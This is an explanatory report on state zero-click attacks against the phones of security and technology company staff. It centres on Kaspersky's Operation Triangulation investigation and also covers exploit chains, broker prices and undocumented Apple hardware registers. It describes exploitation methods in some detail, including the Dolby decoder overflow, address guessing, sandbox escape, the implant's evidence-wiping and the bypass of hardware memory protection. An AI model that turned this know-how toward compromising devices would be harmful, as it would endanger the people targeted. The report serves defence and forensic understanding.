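# State zero-click attacks on the phones of staff at security and technology companies

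## How zero-click attacks work and why staff phones are targets

A zero-click attack infects a device without any action by its user, such as tapping a link, opening a file or installing an app. The attacker sends a message or makes a call that the phone processes in the background, and the phone then starts running the attacker's program. The usual victims are journalists, activists, politicians and diplomats, but some attacks have targeted people because of where they work. The best-documented case is Operation Triangulation, a campaign against the iPhones of employees at the Russian security company Kaspersky, which disclosed it in June 2023.

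Most attacks on phones require the victim to do something. Parker's *Half-Click Attacks* (2026) ranks attacks by how much. In a one-click attack, the victim taps a link. In a "half-click" attack, the victim opens an app or page that shows advertisements, and the exploit starts as the ad loads. In a zero-click attack, the victim does nothing. These terms are used loosely, and The Hacker News' *Citizen Lab Traces Zero-Click Candiru Spyware Infections at Al Jazeera* (2026) applies "zero-click" to infections that came through targeted ads. The distinction between half-click and zero-click changes little for an employer, since no training will stop staff from looking at web pages. It does matter technically, because an ad attack needs someone to be using the phone, while a message attack can succeed when the owner is asleep.

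### Why an incoming message is enough

A messaging app has to accept data from almost anyone who knows the user's number or address, and much of that data is more complicated than text. To preview a picture or document, the phone passes the file to a parser, which is code that reads one file format and turns it into something the phone can display or play. The parser often runs before the user sees anything. If it has a bug, a stranger can exploit it by sending a file malformed in the right way, before the user has a chance to be cautious.

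*Skip the Mac, Hit the iPhone* (Lange, 2026) describes how the known attacks on Apple's iMessage follow this pattern. The FORCEDENTRY exploit used PDF files disguised as GIF images and a flaw in the PDF parser. BLASTPASS hid malicious images in a PassKit attachment, the format used for tickets in Apple's Wallet app, and exploited a flaw in the parser for WebP images. Operation Triangulation arrived as a watch-face file and exploited a flaw in a font library. The phones processed watch-face files from strangers even though hardly anyone needs to receive them.

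Phone makers keep adding code of this kind. Google's Messages app now transcribes audio attachments automatically, so the phone decodes a stranger's sound file before the user opens the message. Project Zero (2026), Google's team of vulnerability researchers, concluded that audio decoders on most Android phones are now exposed to zero-click attacks. Attackers also still target older parts of the system. *Apple Patches Zero-Day Linked to 'Extremely Sophisticated Attack'* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a flaw in CoreGraphics, Apple's drawing code, that Meta's product security team reported and Apple fixed in September 2026. The flaw was a zero-day, meaning that attackers exploited it before Apple had a fix.

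### From the message to full control

To take over a phone, an attacker needs an exploit chain, because one mistake in a parser doesn't give enough control. A chain is several exploits run in sequence, each giving more control than the last. The attacker generally delivers the exploit, gains a first foothold in the parser, escapes the restrictions around it, takes control of the operating system's core, installs a spying program, and uses it to send back stolen data. Project Zero built a chain against Google's own Pixel 9 phone to find out whether such attacks were still practical, and published it in January 2026, so the early stages are documented in unusual detail.

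iMessage encrypts each message separately for every device a person owns, and each device advertises a list of the features it supports. Lange shows that a sender can use these lists to infer which devices someone has, and can then deliver an exploit to the iPhone alone. This avoids leaving evidence on the person's Mac, where investigators can look more easily.

To gain initial access, Project Zero used a flaw in Dolby's audio decoder, which many manufacturers build into their phones. A Dolby audio file can carry blocks of extra data, each with a stated length. The decoder rounds that length up to a multiple of eight before it reserves memory. If the stated length is just below the largest number that 64 bits can hold, rounding up exceeds that maximum and the result wraps around to nearly zero. The decoder then reserves almost no space but still uses the original, enormous length when it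 copies the data. The attacker can choose where the copying stops, and so control how much hostile data spills into neighbouring memory. In several further steps, the researchers overwrote the address of a function that the decoder was about to call, which made the decoder run the attacker's instructions.

Android places programs and data at random memory addresses to make such attacks harder. But the attacker had to guess only one hexadecimal digit, so each attempt had a one in sixteen chance of working. A wrong guess only crashed the decoder, which restarted about three seconds later, so an attacker who kept sending the files would get through in under a minute on average.

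At this point, the attacker still has little access. Phones run each app, and many risky components such as decoders, inside a sandbox, a set of restrictions that confines a program to its own files and a short list of system services. Hostile code inside the decoder's sandbox cannot open the user's photographs or read another app's messages. To get out, the attacker needs a second flaw in something the sandbox allows the code to reach. Attackers often target a driver, the code that operates a particular piece of hardware, because drivers usually run as part of the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system, which controls memory and every other program and enforces the sandboxes.

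On the Pixel 9, Seth Jenkins of Project Zero found a flaw in a driver that the audio decoder's sandbox could reach. Exploiting it both escaped the sandbox and gave control of the kernel, so the whole chain needed only two exploits. Project Zero's *A 0-click exploit chain for the Pixel 10* adapts the chain to the next model, keeping the Dolby exploit with adjusted memory positions. The researchers replaced the second exploit with one against a different driver, according to VPNCentral's *Google Project Zero details zero-click exploit chain for Pixel 10 devices*. Google shipped the last of the fixes in February 2026. iPhone chains tend to be longer. Apple says mercenary spyware typically crosses several security boundaries, gaining privileges at each.

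After compromising the kernel, where a research chain can stop, a spy's chain loads an implant, a spying program that runs on the device. The implant contacts a command server, a machine the attacker controls, to receive orders and send back stolen data. Some implants exist only in the phone's working memory and disappear when it restarts. The attacker then has to infect the phone again, but investigators find much less evidence.

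### What full control yields

An attacker who controls the kernel is no longer bound by the rules that keep apps apart. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, describes the consequences in its forensic report *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026). The group found that someone had used an iMessage zero-click exploit to put Pegasus, the spyware of the Israeli company NSO Group, on a student's iPhone around the turn of 2026. Pegasus lets its operator do anything the user can do, including see notes, pictures and encrypted messages, and it can switch on the microphone and camera unnoticed. The operator can also get the phone's location, call logs, contacts, stored passwords and session tokens, the secrets that keep a user logged in without retyping a password.

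Encrypted messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp cannot protect messages on a phone that has an implant, even though their encryption remains unbroken. End-to-end encryption stops the network and the company running the service from reading a message as it travels between two phones, but the receiving phone has to decrypt the message to display it. An implant on that phone can copy the text from memory, the app's database or the screen. It can also record a call through the microphone before the app encrypts the audio.

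### Who can do this, and what it costs

Two kinds of state actor have this capability. The first is intelligence services that run phone attacks themselves. *Russian hackers target iOS and Android users with n-day exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes a recent example by APT29, a group that Western governments identify with Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group attacked phones through compromised websites and a hijacked Ukrainian analytics tracker. The exploits were n-days, meaning fixes already existed but the victims had not installed them.

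Other governments buy mercenary spyware, which companies develop and sell to states as a finished product. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) mapped 435 entities in 42 countries that take part in this market. In April 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that about 100 nations had procured commercial intrusion software, up from 80 in 2023, according to SOFX's *NCSC CEO Warns “Cybersecurity Naivety” Must End* (2026). That figure covers tools for computers as well as phones, and does not measure how many of the buyers have zero-click exploits. In the same warning, the centre named bankers and business people as a growing group of targets, according to SC Media's *UK intelligence warns of widespread commercial spyware access by governments*.

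Some exploit prices are public because brokers advertise what they will pay. Brokers buy exploits from independent researchers and resell them to governments without telling the phones' makers, so the flaws stay unpatched. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* collects the price lists that brokers displayed in early 2026. The offers below come from Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates.

| What the broker wants | Offer (US dollars) |
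|---|---|
| iPhone, zero-click chain through iMessage | 5–7 million |
| Android, zero-click chain through WhatsApp or RCS messages | 5 million |
| iPhone, one-click chain through the Safari browser | 2.5–3.5 million |
| Windows computer, zero-click chain | 1 million |
| Cisco or Fortinet network device, remote takeover | 100,000 |

Advertised prices for phone exploits have risen over the years, though the sums actually paid may differ. SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* reported that Crowdfense offered at most $3 million for a phone exploit chain in 2019 and up to $9 million in 2024 for one delivered by SMS or MMS. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, offered up to $20 million in 2023 and specified that the end user was a non-NATO country, according to SecurityWeek. Phone makers also buy exploits so they can fix the flaws. Apple announced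 in late 2025 that it would pay researchers $2 million for a zero-click chain, and more than $5 million with bonuses, but many sellers could still get a higher offer from a broker.

Zero-click exploit chains are expensive because they are hard to build. Apple says that they cost millions of dollars to develop and that attackers use them against very few people, which is a fair reason for most of its customers not to worry. But staff at an organisation whose secrets are worth billions are the sort of people a state would spend that money on. A government that already has a working chain also pays far less for each additional target than the list price suggests. The main drawback of using it again is the risk that someone detects the exploit and the manufacturer fixes the flaw.

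Not every attack uses a new zero-day. Citizen Lab believes iOS 18.4.1 fixed the vulnerability used against the Serbian student, and The Hacker News' *Pegasus Zero-Click Spyware Exploit Infects Serbian Student Movement Member's iPhone* (2026) dates that update to April 2025, at least seven months before the infection. If both are right, the attackers got in with an old exploit because the phone was out of date.

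There are signs that finding flaws is getting faster and cheaper. In the last part of its Pixel 9 series, Project Zero (2026) said it was surprised by how quickly it had found both flaws; it had reviewed the Dolby decoder during a one-week hackathon. AI now speeds up the search as well. In *The falling cost of a hack*, Xint, a company that sells AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, tested publicly available models on one critical flaw in V8, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Early in 2026, the best model ran for 25 hours, at a cost of $350, without finding it. By September, a model found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. A complete phone chain requires much more than a single browser flaw, so the result does not translate directly into the prices above, but it suggests that flaws, the scarcest part of a chain, are becoming easier to find.

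### Why a state would want an employee's phone

TrendAI takes the price list as showing why state spies favour firewalls and routers. An exploit for one of those costs at most a fiftieth as much as an iPhone chain and can open a whole corporate network, so a state that wants a company's files will often have a cheaper way to get them than attacking a phone. But unlike a hacked firewall, a phone with an implant can be used to listen to an employee and track them wherever they take it, including into meetings, home and abroad. The phone often also holds work email, chat and documents, and many companies have staff approve logins on other computers by tapping its screen.

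AlgeriaTech rates a compromised smartphone as more valuable to a sophisticated attacker than a compromised laptop. That depends on the job, since an engineer's laptop may hold source code that never touches the phone. But an attacker can hide more easily on the phone because of how its makers secured it.

On a company laptop, the employer can install monitoring software with deep privileges that watches every running program and flags unusual behaviour. If the employer suspects an attack, specialists can copy the disk and memory. Apple and Google do not allow ordinary phone apps such access. A security app on a phone runs in a sandbox like any other app, so it cannot inspect the kernel or another program's memory, and an implant that controls the kernel can falsify what the app sees. The restrictions that make a phone hard to break into therefore also make it hard for defenders to detect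 a break-in. If the employee owns the phone, the employer may also have no right to examine it.

John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab said that a person needs either outside help or a notification from the phone's maker to discover such targeting, according to European Western Balkans' *Surveillance scandal in Serbia* (2026). Apple has said that these attacks are hard to detect because they are short-lived, according to TechSpot's *Apple is warning iPhone users in 110 countries about mercenary spyware* (2026).

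This blindness makes it hard to know how many company phones are infected. iVerify, the phone-scanning firm where Parker works, found 0.7 infections per 1,000 scans of business devices, and its co-founder Rocky Cole estimates about 65 infections a year at an average Fortune 500 company, according to Smalley (2026), in *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware*. Many of the affected employees were rank-and-file staff, not executives, which is a reason not to limit protection to the most senior people. But iVerify has a product to sell, and the figures are weak evidence of how common state zero-click attacks are, because those attacks are the most likely to escape a scan. The firm attributes about three quarters of all its detections to criminals using leaked exploit kits that work through web pages, and the rest to mercenary spyware such as Pegasus.

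An organisation trusts a phone when a tap on its screen is enough to approve a login, or when an app that is already logged in can reach internal documents without a further check. A hardened phone has the latest updates and the strictest optional protections, such as the iPhone's Lockdown Mode. Some organisations hold secrets worth far more than seven million dollars. One example is a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models. A thief who stole its model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) could run the model. Should such an organisation treat its staff's hardened phones as trusted?

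## The attack on Kaspersky employees and how it was discovered

On 1 June 2023, Kaspersky announced that attackers had put spyware on several dozen of its employees' iPhones. *A matter of triangulation* (2023), a post by the company's founder, Eugene Kaspersky, reports that middle and top managers were among the victims. In October, Kaspersky's *Connecting the Dots* (2023) added that the victims also included researchers, and that they worked in Russia, Europe, the Middle East, Turkey and Africa.

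The oldest traces of infection date from 2019, about four years before the announcement. In its first technical account, Kaspersky (2023) reported that the campaign was still running and that iOS 15.7 was the newest version it had seen successfully attacked. The company did not name an attacker, and it rarely does, according to Computer Weekly's *Kaspersky opens up over spyware campaign targeting its staffers*. On the day of the announcement, Russia's main security service, the FSB, accused US intelligence of hacking several thousand iPhones (Rudnitsky, 2023).

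Almost everything publicly known about the infections at Kaspersky comes from the company itself. Outsiders can check much of it, because Kaspersky published the names of the attackers' servers, digital fingerprints of the malicious files and a scanning tool. Apple also fixed four zero-days that Kaspersky reported, so the exploits were real. But nobody outside the company can check how many of its phones the attackers infected or what they took.

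### Why a security company is worth spying on

Kaspersky makes antivirus software and investigates state hacking. Its analysts study suspicious files from customers' computers, and some of these files turn out to be intelligence services' tools. In 2017 the company admitted obtaining suspected US National Security Agency hacking code from a computer in the United States, according to a Reuters headline on Fortune's *Kaspersky Labs* page. An agency that could read the analysts' messages would learn which of its operations they had found, and could change its tools before they published their findings.

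Kaspersky's customers also make it an attractive target. The company says it has more than 400 million users and 220,000 corporate clients, and antivirus software runs with deep privileges on every computer it protects. An attacker with an employee's passwords might hope to reach the source code or the system that sends out updates. Foreign governments may also want to know how close the company is to the Russian state. Eugene Kaspersky studied at a KGB-backed institute and became an intelligence officer in the Soviet army after graduating in 1987, according to Brookings. The published evidence does not show which of these the attackers were after. The company had also been targeted before, and found the Duqu 2.0 spyware on its own network in 2015.

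Eugene Kaspersky wrote that he was confident his company was not the main target. The company's formal statement of the same day, Kaspersky (2023), said that it believed this but was "not certain", and suggested that it was simply the first to notice the campaign. By October, the company had confirmed other victims among outsiders who wrote to an address it had set up for the investigation. Kaspersky may still have been an important target. It had an interest in playing down the attack, and the infection of several dozen phones, many of them belonging to senior staff, suggests that the attackers were interested in this employer in particular.

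### Odd traffic on the office Wi-Fi

Kaspersky has a Wi-Fi network reserved for mobile devices. A monitoring system called KUMA, which the company also sells, collects records from the network so that analysts can search them for anomalies. In early 2023, the analysts noticed suspicious connections from several iPhones, all belonging to staff at the Moscow headquarters.

According to Kaspersky's October 2023 account of the investigation, a phone first contacted Apple's iMessage servers and downloaded what could have been an attachment. It then exchanged data with a server named "backuprabbit" for less than a minute, then connected for longer to one of five other servers. The traffic stopped when the phone restarted. Because the connections were encrypted, the analysts could see which servers the phones contacted, when, and how much data they exchanged, but not the data itself.

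The analysts collected the phones and tried to copy their entire storage, the usual next step. On an iPhone this requires breaking into the device, since Apple does not give even the owner full access to the file system. The forensic software available at the time relied on checkra1n and similar known exploits, which did not work on newer processors running iOS 15 and 16, so the analysts could not copy the infected phones' storage.

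Eugene Kaspersky blamed Apple for this, calling iOS a "black box" in which spyware can hide for years and arguing that users mistake its opacity for security. The case supports his complaint that spyware on iOS is hard to detect, though Apple's restrictions also keep out most attackers.

### What the backups revealed

The analysts turned to backups, the copies of a phone's data that Apple's iTunes saves on a computer. A backup contains only part of the file system, but it includes databases in which iOS records program activity. The free Mobile Verification Toolkit can sort these records into a timeline.

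By now the analysts had to assume that the attackers were listening through the phones' microphones and reading their colleagues' email and chat messages. If the attackers learned of the investigation, they could withdraw and erase the evidence. The team therefore discussed the case only in person, with phones in airplane mode and sometimes in Faraday bags, which block radio signals. These measures would have stopped an infected phone from transmitting a meeting live, but it could still have recorded one, since sound can pass through a bag and the spyware turned out to store recordings for later upload. Leaving the phones in another room would have been safer.

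In 2021 Citizen Lab had discovered the FORCEDENTRY exploit by looking through a phone's iMessage folders, so the analysts started there. They found no exploit, and no malicious program anywhere else in the backups. But they did know the exact times of the suspicious traffic, and they searched the timelines for anything that recurred at those moments. They found records of data use by a process called BackupAgent. Apple had retired that program years earlier, and it should not have been running at all. (BackupAgent2, which has almost the same name, is a normal part of iOS.)

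An extract from 13 September 2022, published by Kaspersky, shows the pattern. At 10:04:11 the process that fetches iMessage attachments used data. At 10:04:54 the timestamp of an attachment folder changed, and twenty seconds later BackupAgent was using the network. The folder was empty, so an attachment had almost certainly arrived and then been deleted. The attackers had removed the message and the exploit but left the phone's records of data use.

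Kaspersky built this discovery into a free program called triangle_check, which it released on 2 June 2023. The program scans an iPhone backup, and Kaspersky's *In search of the Triangulation* explains the three possible results. "Detected" means the program found specific traces and the phone was infected. "Suspicion" means several weaker signs point to a likely infection, such as changes to certain settings files within minutes of each other. The third result is that it found no traces. The program can also find old infections, because the records move to a new phone when the owner transfers their data. But it recognises only this campaign, so a phone without traces could still have other spyware.

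### Capturing the exploit

The analysts now knew that a message arrived, infected the phone and disappeared. To study the exploit, they had to intercept the message on its way in, which meant waiting for the attackers to infect someone again. The attackers reinfected phones repeatedly because their spyware did not survive a restart.

The first attempt used a Mac, since people can receive their iMessages on several Apple devices. Google's Project Zero had written a script that intercepts iMessages on a Mac. The team installed it on a spare Mac mini and asked several targeted colleagues to log in there with their Apple accounts. The network records soon showed a new infection on one of the phones, but the Mac had captured no message at that time. Kaspersky wrote that it still did not know why. Lange's analysis of iMessage suggests a possible reason, because a sender can deliver an exploit to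 the iPhone alone.

Next, the team tried to read the encrypted traffic between the phones and the attackers' servers. A phone verifies a server's identity by its certificate, a digital identity document. The team installed its own certificate on phones that the attackers had infected before, and routed their traffic through a server it controlled. That server could impersonate the attackers' server, decrypt the data and pass it on. This worked for the attackers' servers but not for iMessage, where iOS accepts only Apple's own certificates. A chat bot alerted the team whenever one of the phones was infected again.

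The team first caught a script that only collected information about the phone and sent it to the attackers, rather than the exploit it had expected. The attackers' reply had a second layer of encryption. The script created the secret key in the phone's memory and never sent it, so the team could not intercept it. The team's server then rewrote the script on its way to the phone to use a key the team had chosen. At the next infection, the team could read the reply, which contained an exploit for the iPhone's WebKit browser engine, another for the kernel, and a second program that inspected the phone more closely.

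This second program contained a clue to the original message. To erase the evidence, it searched the phone's message database for attachments of the type "watchface", the format for sharing Apple Watch faces. The analysts now knew what kind of file to look for and studied how iMessage delivers attachments.

The sender's device encrypts the attachment with a random key and uploads it to iCloud, Apple's online storage service. It then encrypts the key so that only the recipient's device can read it, and sends it to the recipient with a link to the file. The team could intercept the file because iOS checked certificates less strictly for these downloads. The key was harder to get because it came through iMessage. The phone saved the key in its message database, but the spyware deleted the evidence after a successful infection.

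So the team made the infection fail. Its server changed a few bytes of the encrypted attachment during the download, which kept the exploit from running and left the key in the database. The team then backed up the phone, extracted the key and decrypted the attachment, a .watchface file that started the exploit chain.

The team obtained the remaining parts with similar tricks. It overwrote one instruction in the second program so that the program sent its data unencrypted, which led the team to the implant. It then replaced the attackers' encryption key inside the implant with its own to capture the additional modules they sent. The code for these substitutions grew from 30 lines to about 400. Kaspersky noted in its June 2023 report on the implant that collecting the chain took about half a year. Few victims could repeat the work, because it needed malware specialists, physical access to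 the phones and colleagues whose phones could serve as bait.

### The checks before the implant

Kaspersky calls the script and the second program validators, because both checked whether the phone was a genuine target before the attackers risked their best tools on it. If the attackers had sent the full chain to a researcher's test device, they could have lost all their zero-days at once.

The first validator ran in a hidden web page that the iMessage exploit opened. In its October 2023 report on the campaign's stealth, Kaspersky says this script tested how the browser handled certain calculations and which features it supported. It also drew a yellow triangle on a pink background and computed a checksum from the pixels. Devices draw the same shape in slightly different ways, so the checksum helps identify the phone's hardware and software. Kaspersky named the campaign after this triangle.

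The second validator ran after the kernel exploit and had more access. It collected the phone number, the Apple ID and lists of the installed apps, running processes and network interfaces. It also looked for signs of a jailbreak, a modification researchers often use to remove Apple's restrictions. To remove evidence, it deleted logs of crashes that the exploits might have caused and searched several databases for traces of 40 Apple accounts from which the attackers sent their messages. The program stored these accounts only in scrambled form, but Kaspersky recovered most of them and found ordinary-looking addresses at Gmail, Yahoo, Outlook and similar services.

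Despite these checks, the attackers delivered the entire chain to people who analyzed it. The most likely reason is that the phones were the targets' everyday phones rather than test devices. The list of network interfaces might have shown that the team was rerouting the traffic, but many ordinary users also route theirs through a VPN.

The second validator could also run on Macs, and it contained an unused function that may have been meant to look for antivirus programs there. As of October 2023, Kaspersky had found no infected Macs.

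### What TriangleDB could do

If the phone passed both checks, the command server sent the implant. Kaspersky named it TriangleDB because its developers used database terms throughout the code, calling a folder a "table" and a file a "record". The implant had root privileges, meaning full administrative control of the phone, and existed only in memory, so a restart erased it. Without a restart, it removed itself after 30 days unless the attackers extended that period.

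Restarting the phone removed the spyware, but the attackers could come back through the same flaws. Kaspersky also found malicious code meant to keep those flaws open. It changed a settings file so that attempts to update iOS ended in an error message. Eugene Kaspersky wrote that the only effective remedy was to reset the phone to factory settings, install the latest version of iOS and set it up from scratch.

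TriangleDB regularly contacted its command server, with a second server as a fallback, and accepted 24 commands that let the attackers read, change and delete files, stop running programs, and track the phone's location. They could also copy the keychain, the protected store for an iPhone's passwords and cryptographic keys, but the implant waited to do this until the owner unlocked the phone. The attackers usually began by downloading log files that might reveal the infection and then deleting them from the phone.

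For other tasks, the attackers loaded modules into the implant. The microphone module appears to have recorded for three hours by default. It started only if the battery was more than 10% charged, and the attackers could set it to stop when the screen came on, so that the owner was less likely to notice. The location module could use nearby mobile phone masts when GPS was unavailable.

Other modules copied data from app databases, including text messages, WhatsApp and Telegram data, and records of which apps the owner used. One module collected the labels that the iPhone automatically assigns to photos, including the estimated age and sex of the people in them, and the text that the phone had recognised in images. This text may matter most to an employer, because staff often photograph whiteboards, screens and documents.

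Some of this code was old. The database modules had separate instructions for iOS versions before 8.0, which were in wide use only before 2015. The attackers may therefore have been spying on iPhones for years before the first infection Kaspersky found, though the developers might instead have reused old code from another project.

Kaspersky said that the attack did not affect its products, customer data or critical processes, and that the attackers could only reach data stored on the phones. Outsiders cannot confirm this. Even if it is true, the phones of managers and researchers could hold a lot of sensitive data, and any work passwords in the keychain might have let the attackers into other systems. Finding out whether they used such passwords would require evidence from those systems rather than from the phones.

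### What network monitoring missed

The malicious messages sent to Kaspersky employees' phones were invisible and triggered no alert. The company found the attack because it kept records of network traffic on equipment that the attackers did not control. Even an implant with full control of a phone has to send stolen data somewhere, which is why Kaspersky's *TriangleDB* recommends network monitoring to other companies. Kaspersky sells a monitoring system and so has an interest in the advice, but nothing else detected this attack.

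Besides the traces from 2019, Kaspersky's published extracts show suspicious activity in October 2021 and in March, June and September 2022, all before its analysts noticed anything. The company missed these early signs even though its business is to detect such attacks, it had a separate network for mobile devices, and its staff knew what to look for.

The office network also recorded only the traffic that passed through it. In the extract from 13 September 2022, BackupAgent had received about 734 kilobytes and sent 288 over the mobile phone network, with nothing recorded over Wi-Fi, so the company's monitoring could not have captured that traffic. If the attackers infected a phone while its owner was at home or travelling, and the owner restarted it before returning to the office, the Wi-Fi records would contain no sign of the attack.

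The attackers could have made themselves harder to find. TriangleDB had a setting that limited file uploads to Wi-Fi, which would have sent stolen data through the monitored network whenever the phone's owner was at work. An implant that used only mobile data would have avoided that network. The attackers also had to reinfect phones after every restart, which gave the analysts more chances to see the same pattern than an implant that survived restarts would have.

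An organisation can route all traffic from its work phones through its own servers, wherever the phones are, although an implant that controls the kernel may be able to bypass this. It can also keep old network records. When Kaspersky published 15 domains that the attackers had used, any organisation with stored logs could search for past connections to those domains, including connections from phones that had since been restarted, wiped or replaced.

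## The exploit chain and the undocumented Apple hardware registers

The chain that Kaspersky's analysts captured used four zero-days, three in Apple's software and one in its chips. The company presented all four on 27 December 2023 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Hamburg. Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023) called the chain the most sophisticated they had ever seen. They and their colleagues had already reported more than thirty zero-days used in real attacks to Adobe, Apple, Google and Microsoft.

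The flaw in the chips drew the most attention. The attackers got past a protection built into the iPhone's hardware by using another hardware feature, which Kaspersky could not find in use anywhere in Apple's software. Nobody has publicly established how the attackers knew about this feature.

The table lists the flaws in the order in which the attackers used them. The numbers come from CVE, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

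| Flaw | Where it was | What it gave the attackers | Apple's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-41990 | Font processing | Control of the process handling the attachment | January 2023 (iOS 16), July 2023 (iOS 15) |
| CVE-2023-32434 | Kernel | Access to the phone's physical memory | June 2023 |
| CVE-2023-38606 | Hardware registers | Changes to memory protected even from the kernel | July 2023 |
| CVE-2023-32435 | WebKit, Safari's engine | Control of a hidden Safari page | March 2023 (iOS 16), June 2023 (iOS 15) |

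The exploit code shows that the attackers built the chain for iOS versions up to 16.2, which fits with Apple's first fix arriving in iOS 16.3. Apple's notices mention attacks only on versions before 15.7 or 15.7.1, depending on the flaw. Those lower numbers reflect the infections that investigators knew about, rather than all the versions the attackers had prepared for.

### From a font to the whole phone

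The malicious message carried a watch-face file. In reply to a reader's comment, Kaspersky said that the file containing the exploit was a PDF, a format that can include its own fonts. TrueType fonts contain small programs that adjust the shapes of letters to the screen, so a phone that displays such a font also runs instructions that the sender chose. One of these instructions, ADJUST, dated from the early 1990s and existed only in Apple's software. Apple had never documented it. A flaw in how the phone handled this instruction (CVE-2023-41990) let the attackers take over the process that was reading the attachment.

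The attackers could not send that process a program, because iOS runs only code with a valid signature. So they strung together fragments of Apple's own signed code, a technique called return-oriented programming. Apple's *Operating system integrity* describes a defence against this in newer iPhones. The chip adds a cryptographic signature to the addresses that programs jump to, and stops a program if an address and its signature don't match. The exploit also bypassed this check.

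The attackers wrote the next stages in a query language that Apple's apps use to filter data. These stages altered the phone's JavaScript engine in memory to run the attackers' script. The script was about 11,000 lines long and scrambled to make it small and unreadable. Through a debugging feature of the engine, it could change the engine's memory and call the operating system's functions directly. Most of its code searched for and modified data belonging to the engine and the kernel.

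The script then attacked the kernel through CVE-2023-32434, which Apple's *About the security content of iOS 16.5.1 and iPadOS 16.5.1* (2023) describes as an integer overflow. The Dolby decoder on the Pixel 9 had the same type of flaw, where a number that was too large wrapped around to nearly zero. Apple's flaw was in functions that programs call to ask the kernel for access to a stretch of memory. Exploiting it let an ordinary process read and write the phone's physical memory without first running code inside the kernel. Boris Larin of Kaspersky called the flaw "easy" and "extremely reliable" to exploit, according to iTnews' *"Forgotten" debugging registers enabled Triangulation exploit against iPhones*. Reliability helps spies stay hidden, because a failed attempt can crash the phone and leave a log.

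On newer iPhones, the hardware still refused changes to the most sensitive parts of memory. The script removed this last barrier with CVE-2023-38606.

The attackers could have loaded their spyware at this point. Instead, the script injected a program into an iMessage process to erase the traces of the attack, and opened Safari invisibly on the web page that contained the first validator. If the phone passed the check, the page sent an exploit for CVE-2023-32435, which Help Net Security's *Apple fixes zero-day vulnerabilities used to covertly deliver spyware (CVE-2023-32435)* describes as a memory corruption flaw in WebKit. A second kernel exploit followed, which used the same kernel and hardware flaws as the script but shared very little code with it. This exploit gained root privileges and loaded the second validator, then TriangleDB.

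The attackers therefore broke into each phone twice. One plausible reason is that they had combined two toolkits from different teams. The second half of the chain needs only a web page, so it could also have worked without the iMessage exploit. Kaspersky's *Coruna* identified an updated version of the Triangulation kernel exploit in a kit that attacks iPhones through web pages.

This arrangement was risky for the attackers because they had already used three of their four zero-days on the phone, including the one in the hardware, by the time the first validator ran. The validators could keep only the Safari exploit and the spyware from researchers.

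### Why control of the kernel was not enough

Each program on a phone has its own set of virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical memory addresses using page tables. For each block of memory, called a page, the tables record its physical location and whether a program may read it, write to it or run code from it.

Suppose a banking app and a game both store data at virtual address 5,000. Their page tables map that address to different places in physical memory, so neither app gets the other's data. The game cannot reach the banking app's page because no entry in the game's table points there. If an attacker added such an entry, the game could read the banking app's memory. An attacker who changed the permissions on a page could also run code that Apple had never signed.

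The kernel traditionally managed the page tables, so an attacker who controlled the kernel controlled them as well. Apple changed this with the Page Protection Layer, which Azad (2020), writing for Google's Project Zero, described as a "kernel inside the kernel". During normal operation, the rest of the kernel can read the page tables but cannot write to them or run the code that changes them. To make a change, it must call one of a limited set of routines in the protected part, much as an app must call the kernel to open a file. Apple says the layer enforces the rules on which code may run "even in the face of a compromised kernel".

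*Explaining Apple's Page Protection Layer in A12 CPUs* (Levin, 2019) described the layer as new in Apple's A12 chips. The A12 is also the oldest chip on which the Triangulation exploit used the hardware registers. An overview of the iPhone kernel's history, quoted in Daring Fireball's *On Apple Exclaves* (2025), dates the layer to the A11, one generation earlier. The overview describes the layer as only partly effective because the rest of the kernel kept most of its powers. An attacker who couldn't bypass the layer could still do a great deal of damage.

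Azad found one way past it in 2020. A routine in the protected part removed entries from a page table but did not always clear the processor's stored copies of them. If the phone then turned the page an entry had pointed to into a page table, a program could use the old copy to write to that table. Apple fixed the bug in iOS 13.6.

That was an error in the layer's own code. The Triangulation attackers bypassed this code by having another part of the chip write to memory for them. Azad, a specialist at one of the best-known vulnerability research teams, had looked for similar methods, including ways to have a coprocessor change memory or to switch off parts of the chip, but none worked.

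Azad thought the layer was well designed but wondered which real attacks it would prevent. Triangulation is a partial answer. The attackers already had access to physical memory and still went to the trouble of using an obscure hardware feature, so the layer was evidently blocking something they wanted to do.

### Registers that no software used

An iPhone's main chip contains many components besides the central processor, such as the graphics unit. The processor controls these components through registers, which are small storage slots inside each one. The chip's designers give the registers addresses so that software can reach them as if they were ordinary memory, an arrangement called memory-mapped input/output.

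A chip might control a lamp through a register at address 1,000. A program turns the lamp on by writing a 1 to that address and off by writing a 0. The command looks like storing a number in memory, but it operates a device. Someone who didn't know about the lamp would have no reason to write to address 1,000 and couldn't tell from the address what it does.

Apple lists the address ranges of its components in a file called the device tree, which anyone can extract from the iPhone's firmware. Larin noticed that most of the registers in the exploit were outside all of these ranges. He found no reference to their addresses in the device trees of other models and firmware versions, Apple's published source code, the kernel, the boot loader, or the coprocessors' firmware.

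The exploit used the registers on chips from the A12 to the A16. It gave the hardware data, a destination in physical memory and a check value calculated from the data. If these were all correct, the hardware wrote the data to the destination. The processor's page permissions did not stop this write, so the Page Protection Layer had no effect on it. The attackers used the feature mainly to change page table entries.

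Larin and colleagues traced the registers to the graphics coprocessor, a small processor that helps run the graphics unit. Most of the unknown addresses lie between two ranges that the device tree assigns to this coprocessor, and the remaining one is close by. Neighbouring addresses could still belong to different components, but the exploit's first action also suggested a link to the graphics hardware. It wrote to a register whose address varied by chip but which controlled power to the graphics unit on every chip. When Larin tried to access the unknown registers directly, the graphics coprocessor crashed almost at once, with an error message that named it. This test is the strongest evidence of the three because it shows the hardware's response and does not depend on interpreting the attackers' code.

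Larin also worked out what one of the registers was for by matching the exploit's instructions for it to a function in Apple's published kernel code that pauses a processor core for debugging. A further test confirmed that the surrounding block consisted of debug registers for the graphics coprocessor. The attackers knew how to resume the paused processor, which Apple's published code does not show, though Larin thought they could easily have found this out by trial and error. He could not identify the block that performed the writes.

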